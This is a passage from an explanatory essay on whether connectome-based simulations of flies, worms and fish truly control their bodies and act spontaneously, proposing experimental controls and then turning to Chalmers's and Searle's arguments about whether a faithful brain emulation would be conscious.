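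The third reviewer also asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's connectome and sensible sensors. The same problem affects controllers that use a real connectome as their architecture and learn to move a body, such as the one Jin, Zhu and colleagues built from the fly's brain in 2026. Because good walking after training isn't enough, the useful comparison is with a shuffled connectome that receives the same training.

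Worm models need the same scrutiny. The OpenWorm project's wheeled Lego robot ran on a simulated worm connectome, but because worms have no wheels, someone had to choose which signals would turn them. BAAIWorm, the 2024 brain-and-body model described earlier, does have a worm's body. But to credit its brain with the crawling, researchers would still need to know how the model converts motor-neuron activity into muscle force, and whether the body crawls just as well when the brain is rewired.

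### Testing the fly's brain model without a body

The best evidence for the 2024 fly model comes from tests that did not use a simulated body. Shiu and colleagues stimulated chosen neurons in the model, recorded the activity of output neurons such as MN9, and compared the results with experiments on living flies. The tests involved no walking controller, so the results cannot be attributed to one.

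The largest test used optogenetics, a method of making chosen neurons fire in a living animal by shining light on them. The team identified 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region and activated each type both in the model and in ten flies. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, so they looked for movement there.

| | Rostrum moved in flies | Rostrum didn't move |
|---|---|---|
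| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 types | 91 types |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been correct for 92, or 87%. The more impressive result is that 10 of the 11 types it predicted would move the rostrum did so. Eleven types picked at random would include, on average, only one or two that move it.

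The model also made a surprising prediction about Ir94e taste neurons, which researchers had linked to attraction towards low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though too weakly to cancel a strong sugar signal. Bitter-sensing neurons could cancel even the strong signal. The team then tested live flies with weak and strong sugar solutions and found the same pattern.

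The team also used the model to predict which touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae activate aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. Two groups connect directly to aBN1, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the model, only the first group strongly activated aBN1, and calcium imaging in flies confirmed this. Based on synapse counts alone, both groups would be expected to activate it. Judging by the model, inhibitory neurons block the second group, but the team hadn't tested that explanation in flies.

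Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% agreed with experiments. Agreement fell to 84% when the optogenetic screen, in which most neurons had no effect, was excluded. The model was least accurate for inhibitory neurons and those that release neuromodulators, as expected given that it lacks background activity and chemistry.

Shiu and colleagues also tested whether MN9's response depended on the wiring. They randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the overall mix of strong and weak connections, and made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second. MN9 responded strongly in every run with the real connectome but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled strengths.

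This comparison was somewhat unfair to the shuffled networks, because the team had tuned the synaptic strength to this response in the real connectome without retuning it for each shuffled network. But changing the strength by 30% in either direction left most of the 164 predictions intact, and the Ir94e and grooming results don't depend on a special setting for the sugar response. So the wiring largely explains how these senses are linked to these outputs. However, all of the tests began with a stimulus, so they provide no evidence of unprompted action.

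### Pathways from the brain to the legs

Minnick and colleagues ran similar tests on their larger model, which includes the nerve cord and has no trained parts. Before connecting it to a body, they tested 15 pathways whose role in the living fly is known. For each pathway, they decided in advance what would count as success and ran a control in which every neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners.

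A pathway passed if the signal got through, largely failed to do so in the rewired control, and produced a result that met the criterion for the animal's behaviour. Seven passed, including the sugar signal to MN9, its suppression by a bitter taste, and two tests of a visual route to the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the escape jump. Stimulating that route made the giant fibre fire about 45 times a second, compared with zero in the rewired network.

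The sugar pathway was much weaker than in the 2024 model. MN9 fired only 1.9 times a second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, and did not fire at all when they fired 100 times a second. The team had used the same synaptic strength with a different connectome, made with a different method of detecting synapses. A setting that works for one connectome may not work as well for another.

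Whether a pathway worked depended largely on its share of the target neuron's input synapses. Pathways that supplied about 2% or more worked at some level of stimulation, whereas those that supplied 0.03% or less didn't. The final step of the escape route, from the giant fibre to the motor neuron for jumping, failed. The giant fibre supplies only 0.5% of the chemical synapses on that motor neuron because, in a living fly, a gap junction also connects the two cells. The model has no gap junctions. The motor neuron responded when the team manually added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

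Two of the seven passes are doubtful. DNa02 and PFL3, which help to steer the fly, passed because activating them on one side increased the firing of leg motor neurons on that side. But in the body the team used, more firing means longer steps, so a fly with more firing on the left turns right, whereas activating DNa02 on the left makes a living fly turn left.

### What the network contributes to finding an odour

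The team then connected the network to NeuroMechFly and placed it in nine arenas with walls and a total of 32 odour sources. Twenty simulated flies, each with different random input, tried every arena. On average they reached 95% of the sources. They reached 18% with the rewired network and 11% with the mushroom body removed. A random walk at the same speed reached 7%.

These are large differences, and nobody had trained the network or the interface to produce them. To know what they mean, we have to look at the interface. Minnick and colleagues describe it as two fixed rules, one that turns the surroundings into sensory firing and one that turns motor firing into movement. Every 50 milliseconds, the software does the following:

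- It compares the strength of the odour on the left and right of the head and sets the firing of the smell receptors accordingly. Darkness in the upper part of each eye sets the firing of neurons that detect approaching objects.
- It runs the network and counts the spikes of the motor neurons for each leg. More spikes than usual make that leg's steps larger, and fewer make them smaller.
- It counts the spikes of the mushroom body's output neurons, some of which drive approach in living flies and others avoidance.
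- It adjusts the steps on one side so that the fly turns towards or away from the odour.

The last item includes a shortcut. The software takes the direction of the odour straight from the arena, without going through the brain. The network supplies only a number called the valence:

v = (approach spikes − avoidance spikes) / N

where N is a fixed scaling factor. When v is positive, the software multiplies the size of the steps on the side with the stronger odour by

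1 − 0.8 |e| v

and keeps the result between 0.3 and 1. Shorter steps on that side turn the fly towards the odour. The quantity |e| measures how clear the difference between left and right is. It reaches almost 1 when the odour is just 1% stronger on one side, so the rule is extremely sensitive.

The intact network's valence is about 1.41. With a clear odour difference, the formula gives 1 − 0.8 × 1.41 = −0.13, which is below the lower limit of 0.3, so the limit applies. The steps on the odour side shrink to 30% of their usual size, and the fly turns sharply. The rewired network's valence is only 0.11, so the steps stay at 91% of their usual size and the fly hardly turns.

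The team also fixed the valence by hand in another arena, which had three odour sources behind a wall. The step sizes in the column below come from the formula, for a clear odour difference and no wall nearby.

| Network | Valence | Steps on the odour side | Sources reached, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | about 1.41 | 30% | 3.00 |
| Intact, valence fixed | 0 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Mushroom body removed | 0 | 100% | 0.00 |
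| Mushroom body removed, valence fixed | 0.7 | 44% | 3.00 |
| Mushroom body removed, valence fixed | 1.44 | 30% | 3.00 |
| Rewired | about 0.11 | 91% | 0.10 |
| Rewired, valence fixed | 1.44 | 30% | 2.55 |

The constant 0.7 can therefore replace the mushroom body without any loss, even though the real wiring gains almost three sources over a rewired network. In this task, the mushroom body works like a switch set to "approach", while the interface determines the direction of turns.

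The scaling factor N gives the intact network a further advantage. The team chose N so that the intact network's valence would be about 1.44, then used the same N for the rewired networks. A rewired network with its own scaling factor might reach a similar valence, and the last row of the table suggests that it would then find most of the sources, provided its valence stayed steady. Using a common N is legitimate for testing whether the real wiring delivers a stronger signal to these output neurons. It does, which is a real finding about the connectome, but a much smaller one than showing that the network can navigate.

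Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their rescue experiment locates the problem at the mushroom body's output but does not show that the connectome computes the turn.

Similar caution applies to walking and avoiding walls. NeuroMechFly's controller sets the rhythm of the steps, and the interface never reduces a leg's step size to zero. Flies with a rewired network moved 99.6% of the time, slightly more than flies with the intact network, and they walked faster. Near a wall, the software sets the strength of the turn directly from the image in the eyes. The network can influence which way the fly turns through DNa02, but the software turns the fly away from the side where DNa02 is more active, the opposite of its effect in a living fly.

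### Replaying the commands

The team also tested whether the flies needed their senses. They recorded the step-size commands from a run, started a new fly at 30° to the original direction, and replayed the commands without using the network's output. The replays reached 2% of the sources. Flies that started at the same angle with their senses working reached 94%.

This rules out a fixed script that happens to suit the arena. It doesn't show that the brain steered the body, because the replay disconnects the interface's odour rule as well as the network. Even a simple odour-following robot would pass this test if its sensors were needed to find the source. The replay is also nearly certain to fail because of the geometry. If the original path led to a source 25 millimetres from the start, rotating it by 30° makes it end about 13 millimetres from that source, and the fly has to come within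 2.5 millimetres to reach one.

### Steering with the rules switched off

In the most informative body experiments, the team switched off every turning rule and stimulated individual descending neurons. The fly could then turn only if the activity reached the leg motor neurons through the nerve cord and differed between the two sides.

With no other input, activating DNa02 turned the fly the wrong way. Activating it on the left turned the fly 269° to the right over two seconds, and activating it on the right turned the fly 219° to the left. Activating DNa01 on the left also turned the fly the wrong way. The silent baseline is the likely cause, as it was in the tests of DNa01 without a body.

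When the smell receptors fired steadily at 120 spikes a second, DNa01 activity on the left turned the fly 116° to the left, and activity on the right turned it 150° to the right, as in a living animal. In the rewired networks, the fly turned slightly left in both cases. This is good evidence that the measured wiring can steer a body. But DNa02 had no clear effect on either side at that level of input, and DNp09, which makes living flies walk forwards, slowed the simulated fly down.

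The interface adds up the firing of all the motor neurons of a leg and assumes that a higher total means a larger step. A real leg has different muscles for bending and straightening, so the same total could mean very different movements. The interface also can't make the fly walk backwards, whatever the network does.

### How the interface can change what a fly learns

In the learning experiment described earlier, training with the punishment signal reduced the valence from 1.41 to −0.33. Because the valence was now negative, the software turned the fly away from the odour. All 20 flies had reached the source before training, but none did afterwards.

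The result depended on how the interface read the output neurons. In another version, the software simply added up all their spikes instead of subtracting avoidance from approach. A sum of spikes can't be negative, so the worst that training could do was reduce the attraction. It reduced the valence from 1.44 to 0.24, and 19 of 20 flies still reached the source. The choice of synapses mattered too:

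| Synapses that the punishment weakened | Flies reaching the source: all spikes added | Flies reaching the source: avoidance subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| All from the Kenyon cells to the output neurons | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Only those in areas for learning to avoid odours | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The two flies in the top right cell reached the source by chance, because the valence was close to zero and they walked past. Subtracting avoidance from approach has better biological support, because experiments on living flies show that some output neurons attract them and others repel them. Minnick and colleagues also wrote down this rule and its predictions before the main runs. Even so, a researcher who saw only one column of the table would reach a very different conclusion about what the same brain model can learn.

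### Controls for any simulated animal

These cases suggest five controls for any claim that a simulated brain controls its body.

1. **Rewire the connectome.** Keep each neuron's number of connections and their signs, change the partners, and repeat the test with many different shuffles. If the behaviour survives, it doesn't depend on this animal's wiring. If it disappears, check whether the rewired network was simply too quiet, and try adjusting its overall activity to match the original.

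2. **Use a random network.** A rewired connectome still has many properties of a brain, such as its size and its mix of well-connected and poorly connected cells. A small random network tests whether any of that matters. If an interface contains a trained part, researchers should train it again for each network, with the same data and for the same time. Otherwise they would be testing only whether the trained part suits the network it grew up with.

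3. **Remove a part, then restore its output.** Compare the loss with the effect of removing the same number of neurons at random. In the arena with three sources, removing 4,608 random neurons still left the flies reaching 2.55 sources on average, so the mushroom body mattered specifically. Then replace the missing part's output with a constant, and after that with a short script. If either restores the behaviour, the part wasn't making moment-to-moment decisions in that task.

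4. **Replay the commands without the senses.** Change the starting position slightly, so that a memorised route no longer works. To separate the brain from the interface, add a version in which the interface still receives information from the surroundings but the brain doesn't.

5. **Fix the interface in advance.** Write down which neurons it reads, how their firing changes the movement and what would count as success, and do this before the first run. Evidence from living animals should justify each choice. It also helps to try a reasonable alternative, as in the learning experiment, and report both results.

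Eon Systems reports none of these controls in its March account. The script would be the easiest to try. If a few lines of code could make the body walk, groom and eat in the same order, the video would be evidence of what the body controllers and arena can do. To show that the brain model adds something, the company could put the simulated fly in a situation where several actions are reasonable, such as finding food while covered in dust, and compare the model's choices with those of living flies.

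Unprompted movements require a variation on the constant-output test. Suppose a simulated fly standing still in an empty dish starts to walk. Researchers can return to a saved state just before the start, hold every signal from the brain at its current value and let the body continue. If the fly still starts to walk, the controller started the walk. If it stays still, they can restore the signals one at a time to find which neurons started the movement, and then trace their activity back through the network.

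## Testing whether the behaviour is spontaneous

Even if researchers trace a simulated fly's first step to its brain and rule out a controller or script as the cause, the step may still not be spontaneous. The brain may have reacted to a small change in the virtual room, or a random number may have pushed a command neuron over its threshold. Biologists have a similar problem with real flies, and they have no code to inspect. One approach is to keep the surroundings constant and study the timing of the behaviour that still occurs.

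### Turning flies in an empty drum

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues glued female fruit flies to small copper hooks and hung each one from a torque meter, which measures how hard the fly tries to turn left or right. The fly could beat its wings but couldn't rotate. It flew on the spot for 30 minutes inside an evenly backlit drum 58 millimetres across.

For one group of 13 flies, the drum was blank and stationary, so nothing the fly did changed what it saw. Two other groups of 13 could rotate the drum by trying to turn; one saw a single black stripe and the other saw evenly spaced dashes. The blank drum matters most here because a fly in free flight changes its view whenever it turns, so an observer can't tell a spontaneous turn from one that the view provoked.

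The flies in the blank drum kept producing short bursts of torque, the tethered version of the fast turns that flies make in free flight. The team measured the intervals between bursts and asked what kind of process could have generated them. The team excluded flies with fewer than 300 bursts.

### Random and clustered turns

The simplest candidate is a Poisson process, in which the chance of a turn in the next instant never changes. A quick check is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the intervals between turns divided by their mean. The CV is 0 for a perfect clock and 1 for a long Poisson sequence. A value well above 1 means short intervals are mixed with a few very long ones.

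Here are three invented records, each with ten intervals that add up to 50 seconds:

| Record | Intervals between turns (seconds) | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly regular | 5, 4, 6, 5, 5, 4, 6, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Poisson-like | 3, 1, 10, 1, 5, 17, 1, 4, 1, 7 | 5 | 4.92 | 0.98 |
| Clustered | 1, 1, 1, 1, 21, 1, 1, 1, 1, 21 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |

In the clustered record, eight intervals are 4 seconds below the mean and two are 16 seconds above it. The variance is therefore (8 × 16 + 2 × 256)/10 = 64, and the CV is 8/5 = 1.6.

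Ten intervals are too few for a firm conclusion. The CV of n intervals from a Poisson process typically differs from 1 by about 1/√n, which is roughly 0.3 for ten intervals and 0.06 for 300. With 300 intervals, a CV of 1.6 would practically rule out a Poisson process.

It wouldn't rule out randomness, though. Suppose a program tosses a coin before each turn. After heads it draws the next interval from a Poisson process with a mean of 1 second, and after tails from one with a mean of 9 seconds. The overall mean is again 5 seconds. The average squared interval of a Poisson process is twice the square of its mean interval, so the variance here is (2 × 1 + 2 × 81)/2 − 25 = 57, and the CV is √57/5 ≈ 1.5. The turns look clustered even though random draws alone determine their timing. Statisticians call a Poisson process with a randomly varying rate a Cox process.

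The CV also doesn't depend on the order of the intervals. Shuffling the intervals in the clustered record would leave the CV at 1.6, even if the bursts of quick turns disappeared.

### Which random processes the flies ruled out

Maye and colleagues tested several types of process in turn, using more elaborate statistics than the CV. They first rejected a Poisson process, because all three groups of flies had too many long intervals. In the blank and dashed drums, the number of intervals of length l fell off roughly as l^(−μ), with μ between 1 and 3. Such a distribution has infinite variance, so the measured CV tends to rise as the recording gets longer. Comparisons between a model and a fly should therefore use recordings of the same length.

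A simulated Cox process reproduced this pattern, so the team examined the order of the intervals. For each fly they calculated the correlation dimension, which describes how successive intervals fill an abstract space, and compared it with that of 1,000 shuffled copies of the same record. Shuffled copies of the fly records rarely matched the original value, but shuffled copies of the Cox process's output often did. The timing of a fly's next turn therefore seemed to depend on its earlier turns.

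Some random processes do have this kind of memory. The team compared the flies with a cascade of ten Poisson processes, each setting the rate of the next, and found correlations across long stretches of the flies' record. The cascade produced such correlations only if the link between its stages was nonlinear, and even then they were weaker than in the flies in the blank drum.

In the last test, the team used half of each record to predict the other half. A setting called Θ controlled how much more weight the forecast gave to past stretches that resembled the present one. At zero, every stretch counted equally, which amounts to using one linear rule for the whole record. If raising Θ improves the forecast, the fly's next move depends on its current state in a way that a single linear rule can't capture. Raising Θ improved the forecasts of the intervals consistently but only slightly, and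 they were poor throughout. The forecasts of the raw torque were much better and improved more.

Maye and colleagues concluded that the flies' turns come mainly from a nonlinear, unstable process in the brain, with some noise added. Like the chaotic systems described earlier, such a process can behave unpredictably even if its rules are deterministic.

### How far the conclusion holds

The test rejects a Cox process without memory, but not every process with a randomly changing rate. The simulated Cox process drew a new rate for every interval, so it had no memory. If the rate drifted slowly instead, perhaps because a fly tires over half an hour, the order of the intervals would matter and shuffling them would reveal it.

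The power law has the weakness described earlier for neuronal avalanches. The team pooled the intervals of all the flies in a group and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes. Flies that each turn at random but at different rates could together produce an excess of long intervals.

The shape of the turns may also partly explain why raw torque can be forecast. Once a burst has begun, it follows a fairly standard course, so part of the trace is predictable even if the start of the next burst isn't.

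The team's own model raises another doubt. It had three coupled nonlinear units, one of which activated a left-turn unit and a right-turn unit that inhibited each other. The team adjusted the model by hand until its output looked like a fly's, but the nonlinear signature disappeared. Making the model unstable produced the signature, but the output no longer looked like a fly's. The team took this as evidence that a nonlinear system has to be unstable to produce the signature. However, no model in the study reproduced both the look of the flies' turning and its nonlinear signature.

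The more basic findings are safer. Flies turn repeatedly when nothing they can see changes, and the timing of their turns doesn't match that of a random generator with a fixed rate. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, which applies different measures to the same experiment, also finds low randomness in the flies' behaviour without stimuli.

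### Neither a reflex nor a dice roll

Björn Brembs, who worked on the fly study, treats spontaneous action as a product of evolution. He points out in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010) that a fully predictable animal is easy to exploit. The tentacled snake, for example, startles a fish with the rear part of its body. The fish's escape reflex sends it away from the disturbance and into the snake's mouth. Cockroaches avoid this kind of trap because the exact angle of their escape varies.

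A fixed reflex isn't spontaneous because the stimulus determines what the animal does. A random number generator doesn't need a stimulus, but its output doesn't depend on the animal's situation or history. It would make the animal turn just as often whether it was hungry or full, and whether turning had helped or hurt it before.

According to Brembs, the brain controls how variable the behaviour is. When researchers silenced some neurons in the ellipsoid body, a structure deep in the fly's brain, the flies still walked, but their bouts of activity lost their power-law timing. Flies can also learn to vary their turns less, as described below.

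Random events may still play a part. Brembs says it doesn't matter whether the tiny disturbances that an unstable network amplifies come from heat or quantum effects. A simulation can therefore use random numbers and still pass, but it fails if those numbers determine when and how the animal moves and the state of the network makes little difference. Brembs calls the brain's control over its own variability a form of free will that comes in degrees, though one can accept the biology without calling it free will.

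### A test for a simulated animal

The test first requires constant surroundings, including light, odour and temperature. The researchers should save every signal that reaches the model's sensory neurons. A walking animal changes its own view, so it also helps to add a tethered version in which its movements don't affect what it sees.

The researchers then have to account for the background noise. The tests with new random seeds and silenced synapses, described earlier, largely do this. The researchers can also try to predict each turn from only the noise in the second before it. If these predictions are as accurate as predictions from the state of the whole network, the noise determines the turns.

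The researchers should then compare the timing of turns in the model and in real animals, using recordings of equal length, the same definition of a turn, and several statistics, including the coefficient of variation (CV) and the effect of shuffling. They should also run the same analysis on a random process with a slowly drifting rate. If that process matches the animals as well as the simulated brain does, the simulated brain's match is not evidence for the simulation.

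Spontaneous behaviour should also depend on internal state. A thirsty fly extends its proboscis when it tastes water. Water alone makes the proboscis motor neuron fire in the model by Shiu and colleagues, but not in the model by Minnick and colleagues. Neither model can become thirsty, so neither can switch from one response to the other. The review *Connectomes* describes such simulations as twins of the wiring "in a single state". To pass, a model would need some version of hunger or thirst that acts on its neurons, and changes in that state would have to alter unprompted walking as they do in living flies. A rule in the interface code that increases walking when energy is low wouldn't count.

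### Individual flies

Animals of the same species differ, and some of these differences last. *Predictable or Not?* quotes the biologist Seymour Benzer, who separated flies that ran towards a light from those that didn't and tested both groups again. The same percentage ran each time. In *Collective action or individual choice* (2021), Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues let flies choose between a bright and a dark arm of a maze, and about 70% chose the bright arm. The team then retested the flies that had chosen each arm and concluded that spontaneity and individuality both contribute to the choice.

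The second test can separate the two influences. If every fly has the same 70% chance of choosing light, both groups will split 70 to 30 again. If each fly always makes the same choice, no fly will switch. Suppose instead that half the flies choose light 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. In the first test, 70% will still choose light. In the second, the flies that chose light before will choose it again with probability (0.9² + 0.5²)/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 76%, and the others will choose it with probability (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 57%.

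Twenty runs of one connectome with different random seeds show how one fly's behaviour varies, not how flies differ from each other. To test for individuality, modellers need several connectomes, or one connectome with different but realistic cell properties. They also have to check for gaps in the data, whose effects can look like individual preferences. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran a female and a male connectome in simulated bodies, each surrounded by a rotating striped drum. The male model turned with the drum in both directions, but the female model followed it only to the right. Muñoz Arias attributes the difference to the female connectome, in which most neurons of the left eye and optic lobe have no assigned type.

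### Learning from its own actions

The most demanding requirement is that the animal learns from the consequences of its own actions. Brembs describes an experiment in which an infrared beam heats a tethered fly whenever it starts to turn left. The fly turns left and right equally often before training, but makes fewer left turns afterwards. Nothing in the surroundings signals the heat, so the fly can only learn from its own movement.

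Learning about one's own movements differs from learning that an odour predicts punishment. Flies seem to treat the two differently, because neurons in the mushroom body slow a fly's learning about its own movements while there is something to learn about the outside world.

For a simulated fly, the experiment needs a second copy that receives the same heat at the same moments as the first, whatever it is doing. If the second copy also turns left less often, the heat has suppressed turning in general. If only the first copy changes, the model has associated its own left turns with the heat.

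### Autonomous agents without a copied brain

A virtual zebrafish has already produced unprompted changes of behaviour without a connectome. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) models an experiment in which a real larval fish with its head fixed sees a pattern drift past, as if a current were carrying it backwards. The fish swims to hold its position, but its swimming doesn't change what it sees. After a while it gives up, and later it tries again. Some of its neurons signal the failed attempts, and glial cells called astrocytes add up these signals and eventually suppress swimming.

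The simulated fish had a body of six segments and a general-purpose recurrent network, which nobody had wired like a fish's brain. It learned in two stages:

1. It swam freely and learned to predict how its movements would change what it sensed. The team then froze this predictor.
2. The team fixed its head, so that swimming no longer moved the view. A second predictor learned the new rules, and the software measured the mismatch ε between the two sets of predictions.

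In the second stage, the fish received an internal reward:

r = |ε̂ − ε|

where ε̂ is a running average of recent mismatch. Swimming makes the two predictors disagree, and resting makes them agree. Whichever the fish has been doing for a while, the average catches up and the reward shrinks, so it pays to switch. A small penalty for effort made resting worthwhile.

With this reward, the simulated fish settled into alternating stably between swimming and resting. Those trained with four other kinds of curiosity reward ended up always active or always passive. The researchers also matched each neuron and astrocyte recorded in real fish with the most similar unit in the network. Around the moments the fish gave up, the network captured nearly all the activity that was consistent between animals.

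The result is impressive but narrow. In the first stage, the team used an outside reward to teach the fish to rest once it had regained its position. They also designed the internal reward to encourage switching between states, and they report that its settings determine how often the fish switches and how long it spends in each state. Matching brain activity around one kind of event is easier than matching it over an hour of free behaviour.

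A later project from the same laboratory comes closer to the test described above. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained virtual flies with 20 different internal rewards and no connectome. Every tenth of a second, the network chose one of seven ready-made movements, such as walking forwards, turning hard left or grooming. The team then put each virtual fly on a floating ball, set vision and smell to zero, and compared nine half-hour runs with recordings of nine real flies walking in the dark.

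Nine of the 20 rewards produced simulated flies that never turned or turned in only one direction. The best reward, DIAYN, encourages an agent to learn "skills" that are easy to tell apart by what the agent senses while using them. Flies trained with it varied in their preference for left or right about as much as real flies do. Activity in their networks 15 to 8 seconds before a turn predicted its direction with 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In real flies, activity in one brain region over the same period predicts the direction with 66.5% accuracy.

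Two details weaken the comparison. The network assigns each movement a probability, and the software uses a random number generator to make every choice from those probabilities. Each run also kept one skill that the software had picked at random, so the "individuality" depended on a label supplied from outside. Training still mattered, because an untrained network given labels in the same way had a much narrower range of turning preferences.

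Varied behaviour may not even require random numbers. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes robots that follow a deterministic rule but still vary their behaviour in ways an observer can't trace to an exact source.

Autonomous behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a model is an emulation. A faithful copy of a fish's brain should sometimes give up and try again without a prompt, but a network that shares none of the fish's wiring also does this. To show that a model is an emulation, researchers still need to intervene on its neurons as described earlier.

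### No connectome model has taken the test

As of October 2026, no one seems to have run these tests in full on a connectome-based model. The published work covers parts of them at most.

Minnick and colleagues state that their model assumes no spontaneous activity or neuromodulation. Their learning experiment paired the punishment signal with an odour rather than with the fly's actions, so it tested learning about the surroundings. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly connectome into a controller, but is about how well the controller moves the body.

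In Muñoz Arias's models, the connectome couldn't hold the body upright, and walking required a separate controller and an imposed "walk drive". In one control, he kept every connection but shuffled the synapse counts among each neuron's outputs, and some of these networks signalled take-off when no threat was present. An observer might have mistaken this effect of damaged wiring for spontaneous behaviour.

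The closest example in the worm involves neural activity rather than behaviour. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes switches between forward and reverse states at irregular times, but more than a hundred other neurons drive the circuit that switches. Without their input, the circuit stays at the fixed point mentioned earlier.

The floating-ball experiment would be a practical place to start because recordings of real flies in the dark already exist for comparison. A silent model such as the 2024 fly brain would first need realistic background activity.

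## What theories of consciousness say about a faithful emulation

Suppose a team emulates a human brain and connects the emulation to a virtual body. Left alone in an empty room, the body gets up and wanders at irregular moments, much as a bored person would. The emulation has passed every test described so far, but people could still disagree about whether it experiences anything.

Those tests compare firing and movement, so they don't observe experience directly. We can't observe other people's experience directly either, but we infer it because they act as we do and have the same kind of brain. Other humans always share both similarities with us, so we never have to decide which one justifies the inference. We do have to decide for the emulation, because it acts like us but is made of different material. Asking it whether it is conscious won't settle the matter, because the team has copied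 the mechanism that makes people say they are conscious.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on causal organisation and not on the material that implements it. Computational functionalists add that the relevant organisation is a computation, so running the right program is enough for experience. If they are right, a faithful emulation of a conscious person is conscious.

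The philosopher David Chalmers published the best-known argument for a view of this kind in 1995. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to every possible input exactly as the neuron did, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. The person looks at a ripe tomato throughout, and experiences a vivid red before the first replacement. If a brain made entirely of chips experiences nothing, as an opponent of functionalism might claim, then the person must lose the experience of red at some point during the 86 billion replacements.

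Consciousness could vanish all at once. Then, for some number k, the person would see vivid red with k − 1 chips and experience nothing with k. Replacing a single neuron would take the person from a full inner life to none, which is hard to believe.

The experience could instead fade. Halfway through, the person might experience a washed-out pink. But the chips send the speech areas the same signals that the neurons sent, so the person still says "bright red" and picks bright red on a colour chart. This person is alert and rational, yet wrong about almost everything they are experiencing. Patients with brain damage sometimes deny that they are blind, but part of their brain has stopped working properly, whereas every part of this person's brain still works. Chalmers found such a person so implausible that he concluded the experience wouldn't fade, and that the brain made of chips would have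 experiences too.

This is the "fading qualia" argument, qualia being the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. It leaves open whether the experiences would be the same, since the brain made of chips might see blue where the person saw red. Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument addresses this possibility. He divides the replacements into ten equal stages. If the colour shifts from red to blue over these stages, at least one stage must shift it a tenth of the way or more, which is enough to see when one colour follows the other. He then imagines leaving the neurons of that stage in place, installing the chips beside them as a backup, and adding a switch that connects one circuit or the other to the rest of the brain.

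Whenever somebody flips the switch, the tomato changes colour in the person's experience. Even if this happens repeatedly while the person is paying attention, they insist that nothing has changed, because both circuits send identical signals and the rest of the brain can't register a difference. Chalmers rejected this possibility as well, and concluded that, under our laws of nature, two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences.

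Applied to an emulation, the argument needs three premises:

1. A chip could do everything that a neuron does for the rest of the brain.
2. A person whose brain still works in the same way can't be badly wrong about their own experience.
3. What holds for a brain made of chips also holds for a program running on a computer.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that such chips are possible. Seth (2025) reviews their objections in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* and largely agrees with them. Neurons affect one another through their metabolism, their electric fields and the fine timing of their signals. Nitric oxide, which many neurons use as a signal, passes straight through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes even seem to protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of harmful chemicals. If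 the chips can't reproduce all this, the person's behaviour will change during the replacement, and it is not puzzling that their experience changes too.

This is a strong objection to chips inside a living brain but a weaker one to an emulation, because software can calculate how the simulated nitric oxide spreads without a sensor at every point. The calculation may need too much computing power or be too inaccurate, but then the emulation would fail the earlier tests, which we are assuming it passed.

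Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. If experience does depend on the material, it would change as the chips went in, possibly without the person noticing. People often miss large changes in a scene right in front of them, so experience can change unnoticed, which weakens the dancing qualia argument. The comparison isn't exact, though, because people who miss a change in a picture usually see it once somebody points it out, whereas the person with the switch could never see it.

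John Searle imagined a more frightening outcome, in which the patient's experience shrinks while their body keeps behaving normally. The patient wants to shout that they are going blind but hears their own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's brain could account for such a thought. All its parts interact as before, so the panic would have to exist without any change in how the brain works.

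The step from chips to software deserves more attention than it gets. A brain made of chips still has billions of parts that physically act on one another, whereas a conventional computer has far fewer processors, which work through the simulated neurons in turn. A functionalist can connect the two cases by imagining the work of two chips moved onto one, then the work of three, until a single processor does everything and the behaviour is still the same. Defenders of integrated information theory, described below, say experience would be lost along the way.

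Functionalists also need a rule about what counts as a part. Seth describes Derek Shiller's worry that the water in a bucket, if divided up in a sufficiently contrived way, might briefly have the same functional organisation as a brain. To avoid concluding that such water is conscious, functionalists have to require that the parts be real and have causal powers of their own, and it isn't obvious that the simulated neurons in a computer's memory qualify.

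### Searle's water pipes

Searle's argument against computational functionalism began with his Chinese room of 1980. A man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, and his written answers convince people outside that he understands the language. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. Some critics replied by proposing a different program, which simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. It seems hard to deny that this program understands Chinese without also denying that the speaker does.

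In response, Searle imagined the man operating a system of water pipes in which each connection stands for a synapse. The man follows a rulebook to open and close valves until the correct Chinese answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand anything. He argued that the pipes copy the formal pattern of neural firing but not the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

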